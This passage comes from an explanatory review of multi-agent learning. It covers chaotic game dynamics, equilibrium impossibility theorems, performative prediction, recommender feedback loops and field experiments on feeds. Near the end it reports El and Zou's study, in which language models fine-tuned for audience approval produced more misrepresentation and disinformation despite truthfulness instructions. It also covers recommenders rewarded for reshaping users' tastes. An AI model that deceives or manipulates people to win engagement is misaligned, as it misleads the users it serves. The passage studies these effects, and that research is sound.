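Unlike cycles, which are predictable, chaotic systems usually amplify tiny differences in the starting point until forecasts become useless, even though no chance is involved. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, showed that reinforcement learning can produce chaos between two players of rock-paper-scissors. In the zero-sum version, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the players' strategies follow a simple or complex path depending on where they start. When the game is not zero-sum, Sato and colleagues found chaotic transients, meaning irregular behaviour that eventually dies out.

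In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) asked how common such behaviour is. They drew a game's payoffs at random, then held them fixed while $p$ players learned. Each player keeps a score $Q_i$ for every action $i$. At each step, the player multiplies the old score by $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the rate of forgetting, and adds the payoff that the action would have earned on average against the others' current strategies. The player then chooses action $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_i}$, so a higher $\beta$ makes the player favour the best-scoring actions more strongly.

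The outcome depends on how fast players forget, how strongly they follow their scores and how much their interests conflict. Chaos is common when players have conflicting interests and long memories. In one three-player example with 20 actions each, the probability of a given action varied by a factor of up to $10^{20}$. Payoffs also went through quiet and turbulent periods, as prices do in financial markets. Players with aligned interests and long memories settled on one of many possible outcomes, depending on where they began.

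Adding players makes it harder to settle. When the players' payoffs are unrelated to one another and each has very many actions, learning reaches a unique resting point only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \sqrt{e(p-1)}$$

where $\beta$ has been rescaled for the number of actions. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. Faster forgetting pulls everyone towards choosing at random, so large groups can be calm under this rule if their members largely ignore what they have learned.

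The threshold comes from a calculation, which Sanders and colleagues checked with simulations of only two to five players because payoff tables grow too fast. A game with ten players and ten actions each needs a table of a hundred billion numbers. The simulations matched the calculation well for two players with 50 actions each, but less well for five players with four each. Random payoff tables also represent roads and markets poorly, because payoffs there have a good deal of structure. The result is a reason not to assume that a large competitive system will be stable, but it doesn't predict chaos in any particular system.

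### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Two theorems place different limits on the claim that players will eventually reach a Nash equilibrium, which economists have often used to defend the concept.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments may depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on other players' payoffs. They prove that no uncoupled rule is guaranteed to reach the Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. Most independent learners are uncoupled, and competing companies would find it hard to use any other kind of rule because they rarely reveal their objectives.

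One of their proofs uses three players who each choose between two actions. Player one wants to differ from player two, player two from player three, and player three from player one. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose at random with equal odds. Suppose player one slightly favors one action while the other two play at equal odds. A small change to player three's payoffs would make those odds the equilibrium, so a successful learning rule would have to keep player one's odds fixed there. But player one can't tell which of the two games it is in, because only player three's payoffs differ. Its odds must therefore stay fixed in the original game too, so it never corrects the imbalance directly.

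The matrix that describes small movements near the equilibrium has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues, which give the rates at which disturbances grow or shrink, sum to zero. They therefore cannot all have negative real parts, as they would need to for the equilibrium to be stable.

The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules that respond to the current strategies and must work for a whole family of games, however similar those games are. It doesn't assume that the players are rational or trying to improve. Rules that use randomness and memory can avoid the theorem's limits. Three years later, Hart and Mas-Colell showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can find a pure equilibrium, one in which nobody randomises, whenever one exists. Without that memory, simple rules fail in some games,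 but those games may be rare. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that, with enough players, a simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one. Both results concern what players eventually reach, and getting there may take a very long time.

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) shows that even if players can know everyone's payoffs, there are games in which no continuous, deterministic dynamics converges to the Nash equilibria. The theorem assumes that players at an equilibrium stay there. It also uses a strict definition of convergence, under which some quantity must fall along every path until the path reaches an equilibrium, and that quantity must be the same at all connected equilibria.

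The proof uses a two-player game in which each player has three actions and the equilibria form a closed loop. The set of all possible strategies has no hole in it. If every path ran downhill to the loop, the whole set would have to shrink onto it without tearing. That is impossible, just as a solid disc can't shrink onto its rim without tearing, so some paths must not run downhill to the loop.

Such a loop needs an exact coincidence in the payoffs, and almost all games lack one. Milionis and colleagues prove that any game without such coincidences has a convergent rule, in which players pick an equilibrium and move straight to it. But this requires computing the equilibrium first, and no efficient method for that is known. They also extend the impossibility result to approximate equilibria in a set of games that is not vanishingly rare, though only by assuming that players stop at every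 approximate equilibrium. The theorem does not cover rules that involve chance.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, argue that the real obstacle is computation. They conjecture that if a learning rule with easily computed steps reached an equilibrium in every game, then computing equilibria would itself be easy, which most computer scientists doubt. The conjecture doesn't follow directly from the known difficulty of computing equilibria, because a rule with easy steps could take exponentially many of them. They prove that easily computed steps would have similarly unlikely consequences for two families of convergent rules, but they leave the general case open and give reasons why the usual proof methods may fail.

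Missing the equilibrium isn't always a loss. The two tenants with the shared boiler would be better off if their thermostats never found theirs.

### What learners can still reach

In matching pennies, the average over time behaves much better than the play itself. Since $a' - a = 4hb$, adding up the steps from 0 to $T$ gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} b_t = \frac{a_T - a_0}{4hT}$$

During the 82 steps in which the distance grows from 0.1 to 0.5, the right-hand side is never larger than $0.6/16.4$, or about 0.04. Player two's average share of heads therefore stays between 46% and 54%, even as play swings more and more widely. An analyst who looked only at the averages would think the players had almost reached the equilibrium.

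Learning is more likely to settle when agents' incentives are aligned. In a potential game, when one agent alone changes its action, a single shared function changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. Agents seeking higher payoffs therefore all try to raise the same function, and learners that take small enough steps can reach a local maximum. The boiler game is a potential game in which the function is the number of flats drawing extra. Learning settles reliably there, but both flats end up drawing extra, which leaves them worse off than if neither did.

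The learning steps do have to be small. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, study a very large population that keeps choosing between two roads, each of which gets slower as more people use it. This is a potential game, and in their version the equilibrium is also the social optimum. Agents may start with different habits and learn at different speeds. Bielawski and colleagues prove that the population settles if everyone learns slowly. If everyone learns fast enough and the roads differ, the population's behavior becomes chaotic, because people overreact to yesterday's jam and create one on the other road.

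Chaos leaves travellers worse off even though the average share on each road still converges to its equilibrium value. Let $f$ be the share on road one, and let the cost of road one be $0.7f$ and that of road two $0.3(1-f)$. At the equilibrium, $f = 0.3$ and everyone incurs a cost of 0.21. Now suppose that $f$ alternates between 0.1 and 0.5. Its average is still 0.3, and each road still has an average cost of 0.21. But the average traveller now incurs a cost of 0.25, or 19% more, because each road carries more people on the days when it costs more. In general the loss is the variance of $f$, so it can't be seen on a dashboard that shows only average traffic. These results come from theorems and simulations, and nobody has yet shown such chaos in a deployed routing system.

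Uncoupled learners can also reach a correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. Drivers obeying a traffic light are in a correlated equilibrium. Each sees only their own signal and gains nothing by disobeying it if the others obey. The light links their actions in a pattern that no set of separate policies could reproduce. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that several uncoupled rules lead to correlated equilibria, and suggest that coordination must come from either the equilibrium or the way players learn.

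Learners don't need an actual traffic light, since their shared history can link their actions. Bielawski and colleagues explain that agents reach a somewhat looser version of correlated equilibrium if each has vanishing regret, meaning that in the long run no single fixed action would have done noticeably better than the actions it took. This guarantee, too, concerns averages over time, and the outcome can still be bad. In the boiler game, the only correlated equilibrium is again for both flats to always draw extra.

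### How crowding affects independent learners

Yamaguchi's experiment tests how the number of agents and the space they share affect learning. Agents move around a square grid towards a single goal. An agent loses 0.005 points for each step and gains 1 for reaching the goal. The grids are 8, 16, 24 or 32 cells wide, and agents fill between 3% and 50% of the cells at the start. This gives 19 combinations, with between 2 and 288 agents in each. Each combination has 50 training runs of up to 1,500 episodes.

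Yamaguchi scored each combination by the share of test episodes in which every agent reached the goal, and by a stability index based on how much the agents' prediction errors varied during training. Small, sparse grids gave both success and stability. Large or crowded grids ended in jams, with success close to zero. In a fragile region between them, coordination repeatedly formed and collapsed. With 16 agents on a 16-wide grid, the group soon learned to arrive together, while 18 agents on a 24-wide grid went through cycles of collapse and recovery.

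Yamaguchi likens the boundaries to phase transitions, such as water freezing, but part of the pattern may come from the measurements. Each score's threshold is set so that 60% of the combinations fall below it, so some must land on either side however the agents behave. Requiring everyone to arrive also penalises large groups. If each agent independently reached the goal 99% of the time, a pair would succeed in 98% of episodes and a group of 256 in about 8%. An episode also ends once the group's total reward reaches 0.8 points per agent, which can happen in a large group before its last members arrive. If the tests used the same rule, large groups could hardly ever succeed.

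The evidence for the pattern is stronger than the evidence that kernel drift explains it. The main text reports that stability falls as grids get larger, yet the appendix reports that prediction errors vary more in the small grids. The agents are also less independent than the title suggests, because they share one neural network and one store of past experience, and only an identity label lets them behave differently. When Yamaguchi removed the labels, the three regimes disappeared, which the paper presents as proof that drift had caused them. But removing the labels only eliminates differences between agents. The agents still change their policies as they learn, so the averages each one faces still move.

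The study therefore suggests that the same learning method can work for a few agents and fail for many. Its results don't establish how many delivery robots would be too many for a city.

### Treating the crowd as one opponent

With a hundred cars that each choose between two roads, there are $2^{100}$ combinations of choices, about $10^{30}$. No agent can learn a separate value for each. The mean-field approximation replaces the individual choices with their average. If $m$ is the share of cars on road one, the agent assumes that

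$$P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \approx P(s' \mid s, a_i, m)$$

and $m$ has only about a hundred possible values. As Bouteiller and colleagues put it when describing earlier work, this turns a problem with many agents into one with a single opponent.

The approximation improves as the crowd grows, provided that its members choose independently. If 10,000 drivers each toss a fair coin to choose between two roads, the share on road one will typically be within about half a percentage point of 50%. One driver switching roads changes that share by only 0.01 percentage points, so a single learner has little effect on the rest.

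Treating the other drivers as an average is less accurate if their choices are correlated. If all 10,000 cars run the same software and read the same traffic report, the share taking a given route can jump from 0 to 100% between one morning and the next. The approximation also fails when one company owns a third of the cars, because that company's decisions move the average by themselves. It fails again when the outcome depends on which cars are nearby, as at a junction.

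A population's average policy can also differ from the policies of most of its members. Bouteiller and colleagues simulated 200,000 learning agents that met in random pairs to play Hawk-Dove, a game about sharing food. Two doves share the food, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks injure each other. The average policy converged to the equilibrium, in which each player sometimes plays hawk and sometimes plays dove, but most agents had become nearly pure hawks or nearly pure doves. This convergence depended on the random pairing. If the same pairs always met, each pair would end up with one hawk and one dove, and the population average would be half and half however severe the injuries were.

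Even in a large population, what each agent must adapt to keeps changing, because the average behavior shifts if all the agents learn at once. The population that Bielawski and colleagues studied was chaotic even though it was infinitely large.

### Remedies and who has to agree to them

The most widely used remedy is to train the agents together, then have each act on its own observations. During training, a critic receives every agent's observations and actions and estimates how good the result will be. Given everyone's actions, the probability of the next state is $P$, which doesn't change as the agents learn.

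Some of these methods also split a team's total value into a part for each agent, for example by assuming that the parts add up. As Yamaguchi notes, this limits what the agents can learn. Suppose two vans each choose between two roads, and the team earns 1 point if they choose the same road and nothing otherwise. If the team's value were a sum of one part per van, the two matching choices would total the same as the two mismatched ones, but the matching choices total 2 points and the mismatched ones total 0.

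Joint training suits a single owner, such as the transport department that runs the speed-limit signs near Nashville. To train jointly, rival companies would have to share records of their agents' observations and actions, and they usually have good reasons to refuse. A company can train its agents with simulated rivals instead, but the real ones may learn differently. More information would not remove a conflict of interest. The gradient learners in matching pennies had access to each other's exact policy at every step and still spiralled away from the equilibrium.

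Another remedy is to let agents learn at different speeds, so that a fast learner can adapt to a slow one that barely changes. If the players in matching pennies use step sizes $h_1$ and $h_2$, then $a^2/h_1 + b^2/h_2$ grows by the factor $1 + 16h_1h_2$ at each step. Slowing one player a hundredfold cuts the growth per step to a hundredth but doesn't reverse it. In the road population of Bielawski and colleagues, chaos can appear even when half the agents learn three times as fast as the other half, and stability returns when all of them learn slowly.

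When the learners have separate owners, it is hard to decide which one should learn slowly. Suppose player one learns slowly and keeps showing heads 60% of the time. Player two soon learns to show tails every time, and player one loses an average of 0.2 points a round until it adapts. No company has much reason to volunteer for that, so someone with authority over the whole market would have to set how fast each learner adapts.

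An agent can also anticipate how the others will learn. The best-known method is LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness. An ordinary gradient learner asks how its payoff $v_1$ would change if it altered its own policy, given the other's current policy. A LOLA agent assumes that the other is about to take a gradient step too, and works out how its own change would affect that step. With $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the numbers that define the two policies, it follows the slope of

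$$v_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta \nabla_{\theta_2} v_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

where $\eta$ is the speed at which it expects the other to learn.

In matching pennies, player one predicts that $b$ will become $b - 4\eta a$. The payoff to maximise is then $4ab - 16\eta a^2$, and its slope is $4b - 32\eta a$. The new term pulls player one back towards even odds, because player two would exploit any imbalance. With $h$ and $\eta$ both at 0.05, the spiral turns inwards, even if only one player uses the method:

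| Learning rules | Long-run change in distance per step |
|---|---|
| Both use plain gradients | +2% |
| Plain gradients, one player 100 times slower | +0.02% |
| One uses LOLA, the other plain gradients | −2% |
| Both use LOLA | −6% |

The simulations by Bouteiller and colleagues are consistent with this. In rock-paper-scissors, a population of 200,000 LOLA learners converged to the equilibrium, and two of them playing each other quickly spiralled in towards it, whereas plain gradient learners split into three groups that each almost always played one move. In the Stag Hunt, two players can cooperate to catch a stag or settle for a hare each. Plain learners ended up hunting hares, while LOLA learners hunted stags, which gives both players a higher reward. In mixed populations, enough LOLA learners could lead the plain ones to hunt stags too.

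Of the remedies, LOLA comes closest to working when agents have different owners, because one owner can adopt it alone. But a LOLA agent needs to know the other agent's payoffs to predict its next step, so it isn't uncoupled in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense. In matching pennies, each player can work out the other's payoffs, since one's gain is the other's loss. A company would have to infer a rival's objective from the rival's behaviour, and could get it wrong.

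The prediction also fails if the rival uses LOLA, because the method assumes an opponent that doesn't anticipate other agents' learning. In Hawk-Dove, two LOLA learners each predicted that the other would give way. They chose hawk about 70% of the time, which isn't an equilibrium, and both did worse than plain learners.

Even when its predictions are right, the agent steers others towards whatever its owner rewards. That helps everyone in the Stag Hunt, where the players want the same thing. But in a market, an agent that can predict how rivals' software will respond to a price rise might use that ability to keep prices high.

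## How people change in response to learning systems

People are also part of an agent's environment, and they often change because of the system built to predict or please them. If a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make a default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Performative Prediction* to introduce a theory of predictions that alter what they predict.

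### Retraining on a population that reacts

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, and looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average error on it. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model in use and write it as $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. The average error of a deployed model, which they call its performative risk, is then

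$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on one piece of data, $Z$. Changing $\theta$ changes both the predictions and the people they are about. Engineers normally deal with only one of these effects at a time. They collect data while the current model, $\theta_t$, is running, fit a new model to those data and deploy it:

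$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

A model is stable if retraining returns the same model, and optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk once deployed. Neither property guarantees the other.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between a stable forecast and an optimal one with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each five percentage points added to the forecast raise the true chance by one. A model trained on the first tosses forecasts 70%, which raises the true chance to 74%. The next model forecasts 74%, which raises it to 74.8%, and retraining eventually settles at 75%, where the forecast matches the true chance. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is 83%, even though the coin then lands heads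 only 77% of the time. Its error is 0.183, against 0.188 at the stable point, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that stable points can be far from optimal, and develops methods that minimise the performative risk directly. "Optimal" here means best for the forecaster, which is not the same as the social optimum, since people may not want a system to make them more predictable.

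Whether retraining converges depends on three quantities. Perdomo and colleagues write $\varepsilon$ for the furthest the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The loss has a slope, which tells the training procedure how to adjust the model, and $\beta$ limits how much that slope changes when the data move. The third quantity, $\gamma$, is the least curvature of the loss, and a sharply curved loss holds its minimum in place. A one-unit change in the model therefore moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$, the slope by at most $\beta\varepsilon$ and the next model by at most $\beta\varepsilon/\gamma$. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

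$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

because each round then shrinks the remaining gap by at least this factor. In the coin example, the factor is 0.2.

Without such a limit, retraining may never settle. Suppose enough drivers take a road to jam it whenever the forecast chance of a jam is below 50%, but stay away whenever it is higher. The retrained forecast then alternates between 100% and 0. However, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that retraining can settle despite strong reactions if the data contain even a small signal that does not react to the predictions, provided that the engineers normalise or regularise the training suitably.

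### Four learners that would each be stable alone

With several learners, the condition can hold for each of them and fail for the group. Suppose several video apps each forecast how many hours a day the average person in a town watches short videos. Each app prepares clips and sends notifications to match its forecast, so every hour that any app forecasts adds 0.3 hours of actual viewing. If $p_i$ is app $i$'s forecast and people would watch for one hour if all the forecasts were zero, the average is

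$$m = 1 + 0.3\,(p_1 + \dots + p_n)$$

Every week, all the apps retrain and take $m$ as their next forecast. If they start with the same forecast $p$, the next one is $1 + 0.3np$, and the only level at which they could stay is $1/(1 - 0.3n)$. Starting from one hour, the forecasts develop as follows:

| Apps | After 1 week | 5 weeks | 10 weeks | 20 weeks | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.30 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
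| **2** | 1.60 | 2.38 | 2.49 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| **3** | 1.90 | 4.69 | 6.86 | 8.91 | 10 |
| **4** | 2.20 | 9.93 | 32.2 | 225 | never |

An engineer who tested one app alone would find a factor of 0.3 and no cause for concern. With three apps the factor is 0.9, so viewing still settles, but slowly and at ten hours a day. With four it is 1.2, so each round of retraining adds more viewing than the last. No possible amount of viewing would then make all four forecasts right, because they would agree with actual viewing only at minus five hours a day.

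Real viewing can't exceed 24 hours a day, but the forecasts pass that limit in the ninth week. If viewing stopped rising at 24 hours, the four apps would settle there with perfectly accurate forecasts. That would count as a stable point, and an engineer who monitored only forecasting errors would see nothing wrong.

The example depends on the apps' influences adding up. If the apps competed for the same attention, so that each of $n$ apps had an influence of $0.3/n$, viewing would settle at 1.43 hours for any number of apps. The example also depends on all the apps retraining at the same time. If three apps kept their forecasts at one hour, the fourth app's forecast would settle at 2.71 hours.

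Having the four apps take turns retraining would not be enough, because each update would still push the next one up. Taking turns does help when forecasts push the outcome down, as when a predicted jam keeps drivers away. For example, if $m = 1 - 0.3\,(p_1 + \dots + p_n)$, four learners that retrain together overshoot by more each time, while four that take turns settle at 0.45.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, prove a general version of the condition for simultaneous retraining. They use a matrix $\Gamma$ whose entry $\Gamma_{ij}$ is an upper bound on how far learner $i$'s best model moves when learner $j$ changes its own by one unit. The spectral radius of this matrix, $\rho(\Gamma)$, is the long-run factor by which a disturbance grows as it passes around the network. If it is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting point.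 For the apps, every entry is 0.3 and the spectral radius is $0.3n$.

Stability depends on which learners affect each other as well as how strongly. If a hundred learners are arranged in a ring and each affects only the next, with strength 0.5, the spectral radius is 0.5 and the ring is stable. An older test that combines all the influences into one number gives 5, so it can't show that the ring is stable.

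Above the threshold, no such general guarantee is possible. Mahrous and Di Pietro construct cases in which noise hides the right stable point and every learning method keeps losing for a time, about 50 rounds when the spectral radius is 1.01. These losses would occur even if the learners shared all their information. The cases are deliberately difficult, and they stress that a system with a spectral radius above 1 is not necessarily unstable.

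They also describe restoring stability by penalising each learner for moving away from a fixed reference. If each of four apps weighs its distance from a one-hour forecast half as heavily as its forecasting error, the apps settle, but on forecasts of five hours while people watch seven. If the apps instead moved only part of the way to each new forecast, their forecasts would still rise, but more slowly. One app could stop the growth on its own by fixing its forecast at one hour, but the other three would then settle at 13 hours, and the fixed forecast would be by far the least accurate.

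All of this is theory. Measuring $\Gamma$ in a real market would require finding out how one company's model would have changed if another company had deployed something different. Mahrous and Di Pietro point out that a common shock, such as a news event, can change both models at once and look like one model influencing the other.

### Chaos among cautious learners

In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study agents that take small learning steps instead of retraining fully. Their motivating example is a market in which hedge funds forecast the same price and move it by trading on their forecasts. In the model, each agent's prediction pushes the outcome down in proportion to the agent's influence, $\lambda_i$, which could represent a fund's capital. The collective influence, $L$, is the sum of the individual influences.

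Piliouras and Yu prove that if the influences are fixed and every agent's learning rate is small enough, the agents converge to a stable point that is also optimal. But for any fixed, shared learning rate, however small, the system becomes chaotic once $L$ is large enough. Either a few very influential agents or many agents with little influence each can cause this.

In their simulation, each agent divides its weight between two features, and the stable weight on the first is 0.7. Close to that point, their formula implies that each step multiplies the remaining gap by

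$$1 - 4.2\,\eta\,(1 + L)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The agents settle only if this stays above $-1$. At a learning rate of 0.05, with each agent adding 1 to $L$, eight agents settle and nine do not. Halving the learning rate raises the limit to 18 agents. When Piliouras and Yu set $L$ to 14 and the rate to 0.05, the weights and the prediction errors varied chaotically. A safe learning rate therefore depends on how many others are learning, which no single firm controls. The proof of chaos does assume that all the agents start from the same model and learn at the same speed, and real funds differ in both.

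Other recent results give weaker guarantees for wider classes of systems. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that if learners have vanishing regret and losses are bounded, a random draw from their past models is approximately stable, even when people react abruptly. The latest models may not be stable, just as average play in matching pennies can settle while play itself keeps changing.

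Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, extend the theory to reinforcement learning agents whose policies change the rewards and transition rule. They study Markov potential games, in which the agents' incentives are aligned. A stable equilibrium exists if the environment is not too sensitive to the policies. Agents that learn independently come close to such an equilibrium at some point during training, with an error that depends on how strongly their policies change the environment. One of the methods studied also converges to a stable equilibrium in the long run.

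### How changing a user can pay

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) models recommendation as a reinforcement learning problem in which the transition rule describes how each recommendation changes the user. An agent that maximises long-term reward therefore has an incentive to choose items for their effect on the user's tastes.

Suppose a user watches five minutes per session when an agent shows him cookery and four when it shows him political quarrels. After three sessions of quarrels, he acquires a taste for them and watches eight minutes per session from then on. With a discount factor of 0.5, always showing cookery yields a discounted total of 10 minutes, and always showing quarrels yields 9. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 50 for cookery and about 69 for quarrels. The agent with the higher discount factor therefore changes the user's taste,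 although nobody told it to, because its reward counts minutes watched and includes no penalty for changing his taste.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) give two reasons why a recommender might get more reward from some tastes than from others. There may be more material to satisfy those tastes, or people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. In their simulation, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning pushed users' preferences towards the same point. A short-sighted recommender, which considered only the next click, did the same to a lesser degree. Making a recommender short-sighted therefore removes its incentive to plan such changes but does not stop it from causing them.

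Carroll and colleagues propose that a company use its logs to train a model of how users' preferences change, then simulate a new recommender's effect before releasing it. They compare the simulated shifts with the "natural" shifts that would occur if the system recommended items at random, and penalise large differences. On their measure, the reinforcement learning policy scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than a policy trained with the penalty. This method would also penalise harmless changes, such as a user discovering jazz. The simulated users followed a formula from earlier research. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice.

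### What experiments on real feeds have found

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) gives the clearest field evidence that a recommender can learn from people's reactions in a way that defeats its owner's purpose. To encourage people to go to bed, a large short-video platform temporarily raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. The boost applied to a randomly chosen group between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and total use rose by 2.18%. Engagement stayed higher for several weeks after the platform withdrew the boost.

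Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had little evidence about whether some users would like celebrity clips, because it had rarely shown them any. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the system then recommended more clips of the same kind. On this account, the campaign revealed an existing taste rather than creating one. The lasting change was in the feed, and people's habits changed with it.

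Experiments on political opinion have had more mixed results. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed, with 4,965 completing the study. After about seven weeks, people who had moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more than those who had stayed. They were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their views on policy and current events, combined in one index, were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Neither their party identification nor their hostility towards the other party changed measurably.

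Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. Among users who started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those moved to the algorithm followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the asymmetry may also have another cause. The 24% who were already using the chronological feed had chosen it, and may differ from other users in ways the survey did not capture.

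If the effect persists, a switchback test would miss much of it, because opinions formed under one feed would carry over into the periods with the other. Persistence would also help explain why earlier experiments found so little, since their users had already spent time with the algorithm. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. This altered what people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports that showing people fewer like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts did not reduce polarisation either.

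Changing what an algorithm promotes may affect people more than switching it off. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking methods, four of them designed to reduce polarisation, on consenting users. It found significant effects on three of its ten main outcomes: polarisation, positive experiences and time spent on the platform.

Audits of YouTube disagree even about what the recommender shows. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), Haroon and colleagues found a filter bubble, in which recommendations narrow towards what a user already agrees with, especially for right-leaning users. Other audits, including one on nine political topics in Germany, found that YouTube steered viewers towards popular, mainstream videos rather than extreme ones. Many such audits use automated accounts that imitate viewers, so they can record which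 videos the system offers but not whether those videos change people's opinions.

The field evidence shows that feeds can sometimes change people's opinions and habits, but none of these experiments shows a recommender changing people's tastes because doing so raised its long-term reward. A system that promotes whatever gets the most replies could have produced the shift on X. Only theory and simulation so far support the claim that reinforcement learning that optimizes long-term reward would change people systematically.

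### Creators adapt too

Video creators have stronger reasons than viewers to study the recommender, since their income may depend on it. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026), which examines how creators handle hateful comments, cites earlier findings that some creators think recommenders favour provocative material and adjust their work accordingly. Some also think that toxic comments help a post spread, which would give them a reason to leave abusive comments up.

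Creators' beliefs about the recommendation algorithm may be wrong, but creators who act on them still change the supply of videos. If enough creators turn to provocative content, the recommender has more provocative videos to rank, and its next round of training data will include more views of them.

*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) analyses the incentives mathematically. If creators must reach a certain quality before the platform recommends their work, able creators put in just enough effort to reach it and less able ones give up. The platform may also show some viewers material that isn't worth their time, because their attention encourages creators to make better work, which benefits keener viewers. A test that measured only the less keen viewers' satisfaction would count this as a mistake.

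### Language models trained to win an audience

Creators can now delegate the writing to a language model and train it on what audiences prefer. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how this affects honesty in three simulated settings: selling products, campaigning for election and posting about the news. For each product, candidate or news story, one of two small open models, Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B, wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different biographies, who each gave their thoughts and chose one message.

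El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for falsehoods and other problems. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original, minus 50 percentage points. The last column gives the share of messages with each problem before and after training.

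| Task and model | Gain | Problem, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | +0.5 | Misrepresentation 0.9% → 1.3% |
| **Sales, Llama** | +5.9 | Misrepresentation 2.3% → 2.6% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | +3.0 | Disinformation 5.7% → 7.2%; populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
| **Elections, Llama** | +4.9 | Disinformation 5.1% → 6.4%; populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | +7.5 | Disinformation 1.7% → 4.8%; harmful encouragement 1.6% → 1.9% |
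| **Social media, Llama** | +2.4 | Disinformation 7.8% → 5.5%; harmful encouragement 1.0% → 1.4% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description named no material. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the reported toll was 78. Training made the problem more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell while the model's posts became more popular.

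El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, corresponds to about three more false posts in every hundred. Their summary also pairs some gains with increases from different training runs. For example, the 6.3% gain in sales comes from the simpler method, under which misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The summary pairs it with the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation under text feedback.

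The increases also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, education, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. The models again became more persuasive, and populism and misrepresentation rose by an average of 19% and 18%. But election disinformation did not change on average, and harmful encouragement fell by about 6%. The evidence that training for popularity encourages exaggeration and populist language is therefore stronger than the evidence that it encourages outright falsehood.

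A test with real people measured only the appeal of Llama's sales messages. In 56% of comparisons (520 of 925), participants said the trained model's description made them more likely to buy. This agrees well with the simulation, but it doesn't show how buyers would respond after discovering a false claim. El and Zou note that real users can use outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which might reduce the problem. The simulated audience never learned to distrust a seller. The model also had no rival learning alongside it, because it wrote the competing messages in training itself.

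A simulated audience may be more realistic if people delegate their shopping to AI agents. A seller's model would then have to persuade another model, as in El and Zou's training.

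## Congestion and overuse when each agent serves its own goal

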